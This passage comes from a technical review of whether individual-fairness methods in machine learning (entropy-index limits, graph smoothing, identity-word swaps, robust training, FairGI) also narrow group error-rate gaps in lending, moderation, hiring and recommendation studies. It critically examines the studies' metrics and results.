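where ŷᵢ is the decision and yᵢ the true outcome. A creditworthy person whom the lender refuses gets 0, anyone with a correct decision gets 1, and a defaulter with a loan gets 2. With μ as the average benefit, the index is

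I = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σᵢ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

for any α other than 0 and 1, which have their own formulas. A larger α gives more weight to inequality among people with high benefits. The index is zero when everyone has the same benefit.

The index doesn't include the distance between people, so it can't measure whether similar people get similar treatment. Suppose two applicants have identical finances and both get loans, but only one repays. The lender treated them alike, but the index counts this as inequality because their benefits are 1 and 2. A model that predicts every outcome correctly always has an index of zero, even if it gives two nearly identical people different predictions.

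The index has a useful property, which is that it splits exactly into two parts:

I = Σ_g (n_g/n)(μ_g/μ)^α I_g + V

Here n_g is the size of group g, μ_g is its average benefit, and I_g is the index computed within the group. The sum is the within-group part. V, the between-group part, is what the index would be if everyone received their group's average benefit.

The split shows how total inequality can fall while inequality between groups rises. The table applies the index with α = 2 to the lender's 200 borrowers. The second model approves everyone the baseline approves, plus ten more creditworthy people in group A. The third is the lenient model from the earlier example, which satisfies equalised odds.

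| | Baseline | Ten more approvals in A | Lenient with group B | Approves everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total index | 0.1275 | 0.0917 | 0.1122 | 0.0556 |
| Within groups | 0.1274 | 0.0901 | 0.1111 | 0.0533 |
| Between groups | 0.00005 | 0.0017 | 0.0011 | 0.0022 |
| FNR gap, points | 15 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| FPR gap, points | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The ten approvals reduce the total by more than a quarter, but they raise the between-group part more than thirtyfold and double the gap in false negative rates.

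The between-group part is a poor guide to error rates, though. It is almost zero for the baseline because false positives and false negatives nearly cancel within each group, so the two groups' average benefits are 1.00 and 0.98. The lenient model has no gap in either error rate, but its between-group part is 22 times the baseline's. More people in group B default, so equal error rates give that group more unearned approvals and fewer wrongful refusals. The model that approves everyone has the best total index but the worst between-group part.

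Jin, Gim and colleagues (2023), in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy*, proved that equalised odds makes the between-group part zero if the share of actual positives is the same in every group. The lender's groups don't meet that condition, since 60% of one and 40% of the other repaid. Even when the shares are equal, a between-group part of zero doesn't imply equalised odds, because a group with many false positives and false negatives can have the same average benefit as a group with few.

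### Limiting the index on Adult and COMPAS

Jin and colleagues then trained models to make as few errors as possible while keeping the index below a chosen limit. The baseline was the model with the lowest training error when no limit was applied. They used Adult, with men and women as the groups, and COMPAS, with white and Black defendants. In both datasets the positive class was the favourable outcome, so a false negative on COMPAS is a person who was predicted to be rearrested but was not.

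As they tightened the limit, the index fell and errors on the test data rose. The group results went in opposite directions:

| When the limit tightens | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised entropy index | falls | falls |
| Between-group part | rises | falls |
| FNR gap | widens | narrows |
| FPR gap | widens | narrows |

The paper plots these results as curves and doesn't give numbers for the gaps before and after. Jin and colleagues conclude that controlling the index has no specific effect on equalised odds. The between-group part was also very small compared with the total, so limiting the total did little to constrain it.

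The details of the experiment make the opposite results less surprising. The researchers trained one logistic regression per dataset and let the algorithm choose only among 201 cut-offs for its scores. The algorithm minimises

error + λ · (index − limit)

and in each round λ is either 0 or 20. For a given λ, the limit adds the same constant to every cut-off's total, so it can't affect which cut-off has the lowest one. Barring ties, the algorithm therefore uses just two cut-offs, the one with the lowest error and the one with the lowest sum of error and 20 times the index. The final model picks between them at random, and the limit only affects how often it uses each.

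Each person's score stays the same throughout the experiment, so the differences between similar people's scores never change. Only the mixture of two cut-offs changes, and each group's expected error rates move in a straight line between their values at those cut-offs. Suppose the first cut-off gives two groups false negative rates of 20% and 35%, a gap of 15 points. If the second gives 10% and 30%, using it more often widens the gap towards 20 points. If it gives 10% and 15%, the gap narrows towards 5. The direction depends on how each group's scores are distributed. The experiment is good evidence that reducing inequality of benefits needn't help groups, but it doesn't test whether treating similar people alike would help them.

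### Smoothing scores over a graph

The experiments by Pérez-Peralta and colleagues come closer to that test. They link people in a graph and smooth the scores of a logistic regression by repeatedly moving each person's score towards those of the people linked to them. The scores here are log-odds, the values that logistic regression converts into probabilities. If everyone has the same number of links, each round applies

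new score = old score − α · (old score − average score of linked people)

where α is now the strength of the smoothing. With α = 0.1, a person at 0.50 whose neighbours average −0.10 moves to 0.44. Each round reduces the same kind of sum over linked pairs that a graph Laplacian regulariser penalises during training.

They compared several graphs. One links each person to their k nearest neighbours, and another links each person to everyone within a fixed radius. A third, designed for group fairness, adds an artificial member for each group and links it to everyone in that group and to the other artificial members. These links pull the groups' average scores together.

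All results in the table are percentages. Inconsistency is the average difference between the prediction for a person and the mean prediction for their five nearest neighbours, so lower is better. The groups are people over 25 and younger people in German Credit, African-American and other defendants in COMPAS, and men and women in Adult.

| | Accuracy | Inconsistency | Selection-rate gap | Error-rate measure |
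|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 79.3 | 34.9 | 26.3 | 11.6 |
| German Credit, nearest neighbours | 77.6 | 30.4 | 13.1 | 3.6 |
| German Credit, fixed radius | 77.9 | 34.1 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| German Credit, group representatives | 76.6 | 33.2 | 15.4 | 8.8 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 95.5 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| COMPAS, nearest neighbours | 95.0 | 6.0 | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| COMPAS, fixed radius | 95.8 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 2.8 |
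| COMPAS, group representatives | 95.5 | 7.4 | 10.7 | 1.7 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 80.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 80.9 | 16.8 | 14.1 | 11.8 |
| Adult, fixed radius | 73.8 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 48.6 |
| Adult, group representatives | 73.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 35.4 |

The German Credit results best support the idea that individual and group fairness can improve together. The nearest-neighbour graph reduced inconsistency by 4.5 points, halved the selection-rate gap and cut the error-rate measure by more than two thirds, while accuracy fell by 1.7 points. On Adult, the same kind of graph made all three fairness measures worse.

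Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also published a summary described as the average difference from logistic regression over all datasets, but its figures are the differences for German Credit alone. Averaging the three datasets gives a much less favourable result for the nearest-neighbour graph, with inconsistency rising by 1.6 points and the error-rate measure falling by only 0.7.

### What the error-rate measure leaves out

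The error-rate measure adds the signed differences between groups in FPR and FNR, halves the sum and drops the sign:

½ · |(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (FNR_A − FNR_B)|

A model that approves one group more readily usually has a higher FPR and a lower FNR in that group, so the two differences have opposite signs and offset each other. The lender's baseline has differences of +10 and −15 points, so it scores 2.5 on this measure. A model that approved everyone in group A and nobody in group B would score zero, the best possible score.

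A fall from 11.6 to 3.6 on German Credit could therefore mean that both gaps narrowed, or that they now cancel more completely. The selection-rate gap doesn't have this problem, and it also fell, which suggests that the model's selections favor one age group less than before. That doesn't establish that either error rate became more equal across the groups. Only about 150 of the 1,000 people belong to the smaller age group, so that group's error rates in any test set are also uncertain.

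On the Adult dataset, the fixed-radius and group-representative models are less accurate than predicting a low income for everyone. About 25% of people in the dataset have high incomes, so that prediction would be right 75% of the time, compared with 73.8% and 73.4% for the two models. Their inconsistency also varied greatly, with a standard deviation of 5.2 around the fixed-radius model's average of 3.4. Some of the models behind these averages may have given almost everyone the same prediction.

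But that would not explain an error-rate measure of 48.6. If everyone in both groups gets the same decision, FPR and FNR sum to 1 in each group and the measure is zero. A value of 48.6 requires the two groups' sums to differ by 97 points. The model would have to be nearly perfect for one sex and no better than guessing for the other, or worse than guessing for at least one. Neither is plausible for a smoothed logistic regression. The standard deviation is also large, at 28.5. The figure may be an error, and it is weak evidence that smoothing widened the gap.

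The 95.5% accuracy on COMPAS is far above what models usually achieve when they predict reoffending. Zhao and Ng's model without a penalty had an AUC of only 0.674 on the same dataset. One of the 95 features in the graph experiment probably reveals the outcome, so the small changes in fairness on COMPAS may be weak evidence about models that have to make a real prediction.

Pérez-Peralta and colleagues also report a generalised entropy index, with a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. When α is 2, the index reduces to ½(1/accuracy − 1), so it contains no information beyond accuracy. The published values fit a different formula, with the error rate in place of accuracy. On German Credit, logistic regression misclassifies 20.7% of people, and ½(1/0.207 − 1) is 1.92, which matches the published figure. Calculated this way, the index improves as the model makes more mistakes,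 so the improvement they report for every graph on German Credit reflects only a loss of accuracy.

### How the choice of settings affects the comparison

For each kind of graph, the researchers tried many settings and kept the model with the highest value of

accuracy − selection-rate gap − inconsistency

This rule selects for both greater consistency and smaller selection-rate gaps, so finding both in a chosen model doesn't show that consistency narrowed the gap.

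The rule can also rank a useless model first. A model that predicts the more common outcome for everyone has no gap and no inconsistency, so its score equals its accuracy, about 70 on German Credit and 75 on Adult. The best graph models score only 34 and 68 on the published test results. COMPAS, where the two outcomes are more evenly balanced, is the only dataset on which the rule clearly ranks a real model above this constant prediction.

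Logistic regression is also not an exact unregularised counterpart here. Its settings seem to come from the same selection rule, which may explain why it is so consistent on Adult and why it is less accurate than a model that combines the nearest-neighbour and group-representative graphs, at 82.1%.

A separate analysis avoids part of this problem by changing one setting at a time. More rounds of smoothing made predictions more consistent without changing the selection-rate gap or the error-rate measure. Larger neighbourhoods also improved consistency. In the nearest-neighbour graph, they had an unpredictable effect on the error-rate measure. In the fixed-radius graph, they had no effect on that measure but narrowed the selection-rate gap without reducing accuracy. Stronger smoothing in each round was the only change that lowered both inconsistency and the error-rate measure, but it also reduced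 accuracy.

Simulated data gave a similar result. In 100 datasets of 5,000 people, nearest-neighbour smoothing cut median inconsistency by a third. The selection-rate gap stayed about the same as under logistic regression, and the other group measures were worse. The simulated features include group membership, so two otherwise identical people are farther apart if they belong to different groups, which makes cross-group neighbours less likely.

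Pérez-Peralta and colleagues explain the German Credit result in the same terms. They suggest that the nearest-neighbour graph gave people neighbours from both groups, while the fixed radius reached fewer people and a less varied set. This fits the theory, but they did not publish the share of links between people in different groups for any dataset, so the explanation can't be checked against Adult, where the nearest-neighbour graph had the opposite effect.

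### Group corrections that reduce consistency

The graph with group representatives is meant to equalise groups, so we can use it to test the reverse question of whether equalising groups also keeps similar people's scores close. It can widen the gap between the scores of two similar people from different groups, because each person's score depends partly on their own group's representative.

This may have happened on COMPAS. Inconsistency rose from 6.2 to 7.4 and the Lipschitz measure from 0.41 to 0.44, while the error-rate measure fell from 2.5 to 1.7. But the correction failed at its main aim of narrowing the selection-rate gap, which rose slightly from 10.0 to 10.7. On German Credit the gap fell by 11 points without a loss of consistency, so such a loss isn't inevitable, at least on average.

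Wu and colleagues make the stronger claim that satisfying group fairness may unavoidably damage individual fairness, but they support it with argument rather than experiment. *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) instead treats the two as complementary. Group fairness concerns an attribute that should make no difference to a loan, such as race, while individual fairness concerns one that should, such as creditworthiness. The paper scores the two separately in an example with six loan applicants. This defines both goals consistently but leaves open whether a trained model that improves on one will improve on the other.

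### The results side by side

The table leaves out the German Credit experiment by Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues, who reported no error rates by group.

| Study and intervention | Data and groups | Individual score | Group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcolezi and colleagues, k-anonymity | Adult, sex | better, nearly perfect from k = 10 | wider, 0.2 to nearly 0.8 in true positive rates |
| Arcolezi and colleagues, k-anonymity | COMPAS, sex and race | better | wider on at least two of three measures |
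| Arcolezi and colleagues, more deletion | Adult, race | worse | slightly narrower at moderate levels |
| Jin and colleagues, limit on the index | Adult, sex | better, but ignores similarity | wider in FPR and FNR |
| Jin and colleagues, limit on the index | COMPAS, race | better, but ignores similarity | narrower in FPR and FNR |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, nearest neighbours | German Credit, age | better, 34.9 to 30.4 | smaller combined measure, 11.6 to 3.6 |
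| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, nearest neighbours | COMPAS, race | slightly better, 6.2 to 6.0 | smaller combined measure, 2.5 to 1.9 |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, nearest neighbours | Adult, sex | worse, 7.3 to 16.8 | larger combined measure, 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, fixed radius | Adult, sex | better, 7.3 to 3.4 | larger combined measure, 5.1 to 48.6 |
| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, group representatives | COMPAS, race | worse, 6.2 to 7.4 | smaller combined measure, 2.5 to 1.7 |

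The dataset seems to matter as much as the intervention. For sex on Adult, all three interventions in the table that improved the individual score widened the group gaps, though the fixed-radius result is doubtful. The individual score and the group gaps improved together only on German Credit and COMPAS. Men and women in Adult may differ so much in features such as occupation and working hours that most people's nearest neighbours are of the same sex, in which case smoothing would do little to narrow the group gaps. The anonymisation results on COMPAS don't fit this pattern, but anonymisation makes people match on the group attribute itself, which would keep similar pairs within groups on any dataset.

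This explanation is still a hypothesis, because none of the three studies counted how many similar pairs contained people from different groups. The quality of the evidence also differs between the two sides. The favourable results depend on a combined measure that can hide large gaps, or on an index that doesn't compare similar people. The strongest unfavourable result, the fourfold rise on Adult, is based on a direct measurement of one error rate, but the gain in individual fairness there comes largely from making records identical. To settle the question, an experiment would need to choose similar pairs using the original features, compare a smoothed model with the same model trained without regularisation, and report the FPR gap, the FNR gap and the share of similar pairs that contain people from different groups.

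## Evidence from text, speech, networks and recommendations

In text, evaluators can replace a word that names one group with a word that names another, so that the two texts in every similar pair refer to different groups. Research on speech, networks and recommendations uses other kinds of pairs, or none.

### Swapping names and identity words

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) describes a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. The paper measures such differences with what this report calls the *swap gap*, the average absolute difference between a text's score and the scores of its altered copies. The swap gap applies attribute-swap consistency to scores instead of decisions.

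To test a model on CVs, researchers usually change the applicant's name. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tests both a changed name and a line at the top of the CV stating, for example, the applicant's ethnicity. The group being compared is the applicant's own in CV tests, but in content moderation it is usually the group that a comment mentions, so a gap in false positive rates means that the filter flags harmless comments about one group more often than harmless comments about another.

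Swapping one identity term for another can change the meaning of a text. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good filter should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group. They expected fewer asymmetric pairs among non-toxic comments, so they report the swap gap separately for toxic and non-toxic text.

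Other swaps produce nonsense. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic replacement turned "coming out as female" into "coming out as young", and "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina". One method made a Dutch idiom about blackening someone's reputation meaningless by changing the colour. A model that scores these copies differently from the originals may be reacting to the broken sentence.

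Even a sensible swap needs a control, because a model's output can change for reasons unrelated to the group. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* runs the original CVs several times to measure how much the scores vary without a swap. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) studies CV summaries written by language models, and compares swaps between groups with swaps between two names from the same group. It calls a change in how subjective the summary sounds large if it exceeds 95% of the changes from same-group swaps. For GPT-4o-mini, about 5.3% of cross-group swaps caused a large change even among the pairs of groups with the highest rates, compared with 5% of same-group swaps. Without this control, an evaluator would have attributed nearly all of the large changes to group membership.

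### Penalising the swap gap

The experiment by Garg and colleagues is still one of the clearest comparisons of swap gaps with group error rates, though it is old and its convolutional neural networks are far simpler than current language models. They trained the networks on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments and tested fairness on comments from another forum. One method, counterfactual logit pairing, penalised the difference between the log-odds scores of a comment and a randomly altered copy. The baseline had the same settings without the penalty.

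They also tried two simpler methods. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same placeholder, and augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, keeping their original labels. A positive prediction means "toxic". The table shows averages over ten training runs. The FPR and FNR gaps are the average absolute differences in those rates between pairs of identity words, such as "gay" and "Muslim".

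| | Swap gap, non-toxic | Swap gap, toxic | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty weight 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Penalty weight 1 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Penalty weight 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

The strongest penalty almost eliminated the swap gap and halved the FPR gap, but it widened the FNR gap by more than a third. The weakest penalty narrowed all the gaps, although the drop in the FNR gap from 0.082 to 0.078 may be noise. AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so it did not reflect these changes.

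Swap consistency can't guarantee equal error rates. Blindness makes the swap gap exactly zero for the listed words, yet error-rate gaps of 4 and 11 percentage points remain. These must come mostly from differences in the rest of the text.

Suppose 100 toxic comments mention group A and 100 mention group B. In 30 of the comments that mention A and 10 of those that mention B, the only sign of toxicity is the group's name used as an insult. The baseline treats A's name as a sign of toxicity but not B's, so it misses none of the comments that mention A and 10 of those that mention B. A model that ignores both names misses 30 and 10, respectively. Its swap gap is zero, but the FNR gap doubles from 10 points to 20.

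Garg and colleagues found some evidence of this. With the strongest penalty, the model missed 83 toxic comments that the baseline had caught, and caught 20 that the baseline had missed. One of the researchers judged that 27 of the 83 had asymmetric pairs, compared with none of the 20. That explains part of the loss, but not the other 56 new misses.

A model can also treat similar sentences consistently by making the same mistake on both. The blind model scored both "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" at 0.61. Both sentences are harmless, but it flagged them because their scores were above the cut-off of 0.5. The baseline had flagged only one. The model with the strongest penalty scored both at 0.14, so it flagged neither.

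The gain hardly extended to new words. For identity words that the penalty hadn't covered in training, the swap gap in non-toxic comments fell only from 0.091 to 0.076. An evaluator should therefore hold back some names or identity words for the test.

### Training against synonym swaps

Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) asked in *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* whether training a model to ignore small changes of wording would also equalise error rates across groups. They used two methods that aim to guarantee that a prediction stays correct when words are replaced by near-synonyms. The original lists of substitutes contained no direct swaps such as "boy" for "girl", so a text and its altered version mostly referred to the same group. A second version of the lists added swaps between male and female words.

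The table gives results for Jigsaw, a large collection of online comments. Guaranteed accuracy is the share of comments that the model is certain to classify correctly under every allowed substitution. The last two columns add up each group's absolute distance from the overall rate. These sums grow with the number of groups, so they aren't comparable with the gaps that Garg and colleagues report.

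| | AUC | Guaranteed accuracy | FPR differences | TPR differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, baseline | 0.957 | 0.270 | 0.197 | 0.311 |
| With synonym training | 0.913 | 0.934 | 0.005 | 0.179 |
| With gender swaps as well | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| BERT, baseline | 0.914 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.263 |
| With synonym training | 0.918 | 0.967 | 0.144 | 0.142 |
| With gender swaps as well | 0.968 | 0.917 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

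Synonym training reduced the combined differences from 0.508 to 0.184 in the convolutional network and from 0.553 to 0.286 in BERT, an early language model. Guaranteed accuracy differs from a swap gap because it also depends on whether the prediction is right. BERT's combined differences fell by almost half, but its guaranteed accuracy rose by less than two points.

The near-zero FPR figure for the convolutional network may be misleading, because a model that flags almost nothing has an FPR close to zero in every group. Pruksachatkun and colleagues warn that their measures ignore how well a model performs. Overall error rates would show whether the network flags almost nothing, but the paper gives only the differences and AUC, which fell from 0.957 to 0.913.

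Adding gender swaps to synonym training made the combined differences worse on Jigsaw. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this was because the added words covered only men and women, while the test also included sexual orientation and other gender identities. On Bias in Bios, a dataset for predicting occupations from biographies, the test groups were men and women, which matched the swaps. There, the same addition reduced the differences in true positive rates from 0.127 to 0.104 in the convolutional network and from 0.134 to 0.097 in BERT.

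### Language models in hiring and moderation

Recent studies of large language models often test name or identity swaps, but they seldom also compare a mitigated model with its baseline and report group error rates. No published study of hiring or lending appears to do all three.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) gave fourteen models the same applications under White-coded and Black-coded names and asked whether the employer should call the applicant back. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White-coded names by 2.12 percentage points. Every model released from July 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black-coded names.

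These figures are differences in selection rates, which can hide inconsistent treatment. GPT-3.5-turbo called back only the White-coded applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443. The gap of 2.12 points implies about 24,000 pairs in total, so the name changed the decision in about 5.8% of them. If those inconsistent decisions had been split evenly between the two groups, the gap would have been zero. A newer model without a gap might still treat many applications that differ only in the name differently.

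Calculating error rates in a hiring study also requires knowing who was suitable for the job. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* uses a second dataset that labels each CV as a fit or not a fit for a job description, but it omits the additional bias analysis on this dataset because of the computation required. Running the name swaps on this dataset would allow a comparison of false rejections between groups.

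*Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tests whether changed prompts make a model's ratings of call-centre workers more consistent, but it measures only how often a swap changes the verdict and how much it changes the score, not group error rates. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) measures both identity swaps and group error rates in commercial moderation services, but it is an audit and has no mitigated version to compare.

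### Dutch hate speech and court records

Among moderation studies, Bauer and colleagues come closest to the full comparison, although they used BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, rather than a current large language model. They used four methods to generate altered copies of 2,649 posts and trained the baseline further on each set. For the fairness test, they inserted 85 identity terms into 17 toxic and 17 non-toxic phrases, such as "destroy [term]" and "hug [term]".

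| Source of altered copies | Swap gap, toxic | Swap gap, non-toxic | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Language model, free choice of term | 0.26 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Language model, fixed list | 0.32 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| Swaps filtered by sentence likelihood | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Dictionary of matching terms | 0.28 | 0.003 | 0.36 |

The method that kept only plausible sentences worked best, cutting the average swap gap from 0.24 to 0.10 and the equalised odds difference from 0.53 to 0.11. But all four methods made the model less consistent on toxic phrases, which the average gap does not show.

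The test's design makes joint improvement more likely. Every term appears in every phrase, so the surrounding text is the same for every group and any difference in error rates must come from the terms. A model with no swap gap on this test would therefore have equal error rates across groups. The same doesn't hold for real comments, as the blind model in the earlier experiment showed.

The baseline also had less training than the other models, so the altered copies may not explain the whole change. On ordinary test posts, the best model caught 81% of offensive posts, compared with 91% for the baseline, and its precision was 0.77, up from 0.63. These figures imply that it labelled about a quarter fewer posts offensive, which may explain some of the gain in consistency on harmless phrases.

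Gregio, Pons and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries*, tested a large language model, Llama 3 8B, on COMPAS records written as text. Their method, which requires no retraining, makes copies of each record with sensitive attributes such as race altered, and asks the model about each copy. If the share of copies that get the original answer falls below a threshold, the method reverses that answer. They measured differences between African-American and Caucasian defendants in true positive, false positive and other rates, and report improvements of up to 27 percentage points.

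That figure is a best case because some of the eight prompts deliberately contained biased examples, such as ones that linked every African-American defendant with reoffending. An ordinary prompt may leave less bias to remove. The reversal rule can reduce consistency. If eight of ten copies get the original answer and the threshold is 0.9, the method switches to the answer that only two copies received. At a threshold of one half, it would follow the majority.

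### Speech and the distance between groups

Chien and Lee (2024), in *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, tested whether correcting for group fairness makes individual fairness worse, not whether improving individual fairness helps groups. Their models recognise emotions in speech, and the groups are the men and women who labelled the recordings, not the speakers. The datasets are IEMOCAP, with 5,618 recordings and six raters, and BIIC-Podcast, with 61,469 recordings and 89 raters.

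Chien and Lee trained their models to remove information about the raters' gender. They measured individual fairness as consistency among 20 nearest neighbours, and group fairness with a parity score based on how often the model predicts each emotion. The parity score doesn't account for whether predictions are correct, so the experiment provides no evidence about group error rates.

As Chien and Lee applied the correction to more of the recordings on which men and women disagreed, parity improved and consistency fell. Consistency fell most when they used more than 70% of these recordings. Differences in consistency generally stayed below 4% on IEMOCAP but reached around 20% on BIIC-Podcast, which they attribute to BIIC-Podcast's larger and more varied set of raters.

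They also divided the disputed recordings into quarters by Wasserstein distance, another name for the earth mover's distance, and trained on each quarter separately. These are averages of the published scores for the four emotions:

| Distance | IEMOCAP, parity score | IEMOCAP, consistency | BIIC-Podcast, parity score | BIIC-Podcast, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter | 0.219 | 0.639 | 0.359 | 0.650 |
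| Second quarter | 0.215 | 0.635 | 0.356 | 0.638 |
| Third quarter | 0.218 | 0.637 | 0.340 | 0.575 |
| Largest quarter | 0.206 | 0.600 | 0.323 | 0.576 |

Lower parity scores and higher consistency are better. Where the distance between groups was large, the model was fairer to groups and less consistent between individuals. This agrees with the theory that the two aims conflict more when groups are far apart. But the quarters contain different recordings, and the table has no uncorrected baseline for each one, so some quarters may have been harder to classify consistently.

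### Individual fairness within groups

One way to reduce this conflict is to stop comparing people across groups. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Fairness Divide*, do this in FairGI, a method for graph neural networks. Their measure for a group p is

L_p = (1/n_p) Σ Mᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², over pairs i, j in group p

where Mᵢⱼ is the similarity of two people, z is the model's output for each, and n_p is the number of similar pairs in the group. It is a graph Laplacian penalty without the links between groups.

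Suppose the lender adds 0.05 to every score in group B to approve more of its creditworthy members. Differences within group B stay the same, so the restricted penalty doesn't change. A penalty that included cross-group pairs would rise if the new scores moved away from those of similar people in group A. The restriction lets the engineers adjust groups separately, but the penalty then doesn't count cases where an applicant from group A loses a loan to someone in group B with identical finances.

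FairGI closes the group gaps with a separate part of its training. A second network learns to predict each person's group from the main model's internal representation, while the main model learns to prevent this. Another loss term penalizes correlation between predictions and group.

The experiments cover a social network (Pokec-n), basketball players (NBA) and credit card customers (Credit). In the table, individual unfairness includes all similar pairs, even those whose members belong to different groups. The FNR gaps are in percentage points.

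| | Pokec-n, unfairness | Pokec-n, FNR gap | NBA, unfairness | NBA, FNR gap | Credit, unfairness | Credit, FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graph network | 899.5 | 3.2 | 17.9 | 10.0 | 39.1 | 13.9 |
| InFoRM, individual fairness | 238.4 | 3.6 | 18.8 | 12.8 | 33.6 | 14.8 |
| GUIDE, individual fairness | 101.8 | 0.8 | 19.8 | 10.5 | 1.9 | 13.5 |
| FairGNN, group fairness | 192.3 | 2.0 | 18.5 | 0.6 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
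| FairGI, both | 67.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

The GUIDE results are the most direct evidence on whether gains in individual fairness reach group error rates. On Credit, GUIDE reduced measured individual unfairness by 95% but left the gap in false negative rates (FNR) almost unchanged. On Pokec-n, it reduced both individual unfairness and the FNR gap. InFoRM made predictions much more consistent on Pokec-n but did not narrow the FNR gap. None of these comparisons covers false positive rates.

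Zhan and colleagues conclude that methods for group fairness struggle with individual fairness, but their numbers don't clearly support this. FairGNN had lower individual unfairness than InFoRM on all three datasets, although the difference on NBA is well within the variation between runs. Halving every output would also cut measured unfairness by three quarters without changing anyone's rank, so FairGI's drop from 17.9 to 0.1 on NBA may partly reflect smaller outputs.

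A separate test removed only the within-group penalty from FairGI, which gives a close equivalent of an unregularised baseline. On the Credit dataset, individual unfairness within groups rose, and so did the gaps between groups in selection rates and true positive rates. The penalty therefore helped to narrow those gaps even though it never compared people across groups. However, the model was already being trained to equalise groups, and Zhan and colleagues ran this test on only one dataset.

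### Recommendations that are fair on average

In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly a recommender system distributes good recommendations between groups of users and between individual users. Earlier studies had used different measures for the two, so group and individual scores weren't comparable. Rampisela and colleagues used the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index for both. The Gini index is zero when everyone gets equally good recommendations and approaches 1 when a few users get all the good ones.

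They tested four language models with two prompts each, on films, jobs and music. For each user they calculated NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant items near the top of the list. The group figures use each group's average NDCG, with groups defined by three attributes at once, such as gender, age and occupation. These are the results for GLM-4-9B with a prompt that left out the sensitive attributes:

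| | Gini between groups | Gini between individuals | Users with at least one relevant item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.130 | 0.705 | 37.7% |
| Jobs | 0.828 | 0.956 | 5.4% |
| Music | 0.162 | 0.462 | 65.8% |

All eight combinations of model and prompt produced less equal results between individuals than between groups, on every dataset and by all three measures. For films and music, the results were fairly equal between groups but far less equal between individuals. For jobs, they were very unequal at both levels, and some groups contained only one user.

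Averaging within groups explains much of the difference between group and individual inequality. If half the users in each of two groups score 1 and the other half score 0, both groups average 0.5, so the Gini index is zero between groups but 0.5 between individuals. Most of the inequality in the films data comes from the 62.3% of users who received no relevant recommendations. Their zero scores alone put the individual Gini index at 0.623 or higher, regardless of how the other users score.

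These scores don't compare similar users, so they measure equality of outcomes rather than individual fairness in the usual sense. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, acknowledge this weakness in the existing measures. Their replacement, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), is the average over all pairs of users of

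similarity of the two users × |difference in recommendation quality|

Similarity between users depends on what they watched or listened to before. The score rises when two users with the same history get recommendations of very different quality, and pairs with nothing in common don't affect it.

PUF can still give good scores to poor recommenders. Rampisela and colleagues tested seven recommenders on four datasets. When they measured quality with NDCG, the recommender with the lowest average quality had the best PUF score on three of the datasets. If nearly everyone gets poor recommendations, similar users can't differ much in the quality they receive. PUF also hasn't yet been compared with group gaps, and neither study tested a fairness intervention. The studies show that group averages can hide large differences between users, but not whether reducing those differences would narrow a group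 gap.

### Which pairs cross group lines

The settings differ most in whom they compare.

| Setting | Do similar pairs cross group lines? | Individual measure | Group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, strongest penalty | always | much better | FPR narrower, FNR wider |
| Bauer and colleagues, best method | always | better on average, worse on toxic phrases | narrower |
| Pruksachatkun and colleagues, synonym training | rarely | greater robustness, no swap gap | narrower |
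| GUIDE on Credit | not reported | much better | FNR almost unchanged |
| FairGI on Credit | never in the penalty | much better | FNR narrower, with a separate group correction |
| Chien and Lee, group correction | not reported | worse | better parity, no error rates |

The false positives in the first experiment fit the theory about cross-group pairs. The baseline treated some identity words as signs of toxicity in harmless comments, and correcting this halved the gap in false positive rates. The false negatives show a limit of artificial pairs. Each pair matched comments about different groups, but the altered copies didn't resemble real toxic comments about those other groups. The model could therefore treat both comments in every pair alike and still miss more toxic comments about one group.

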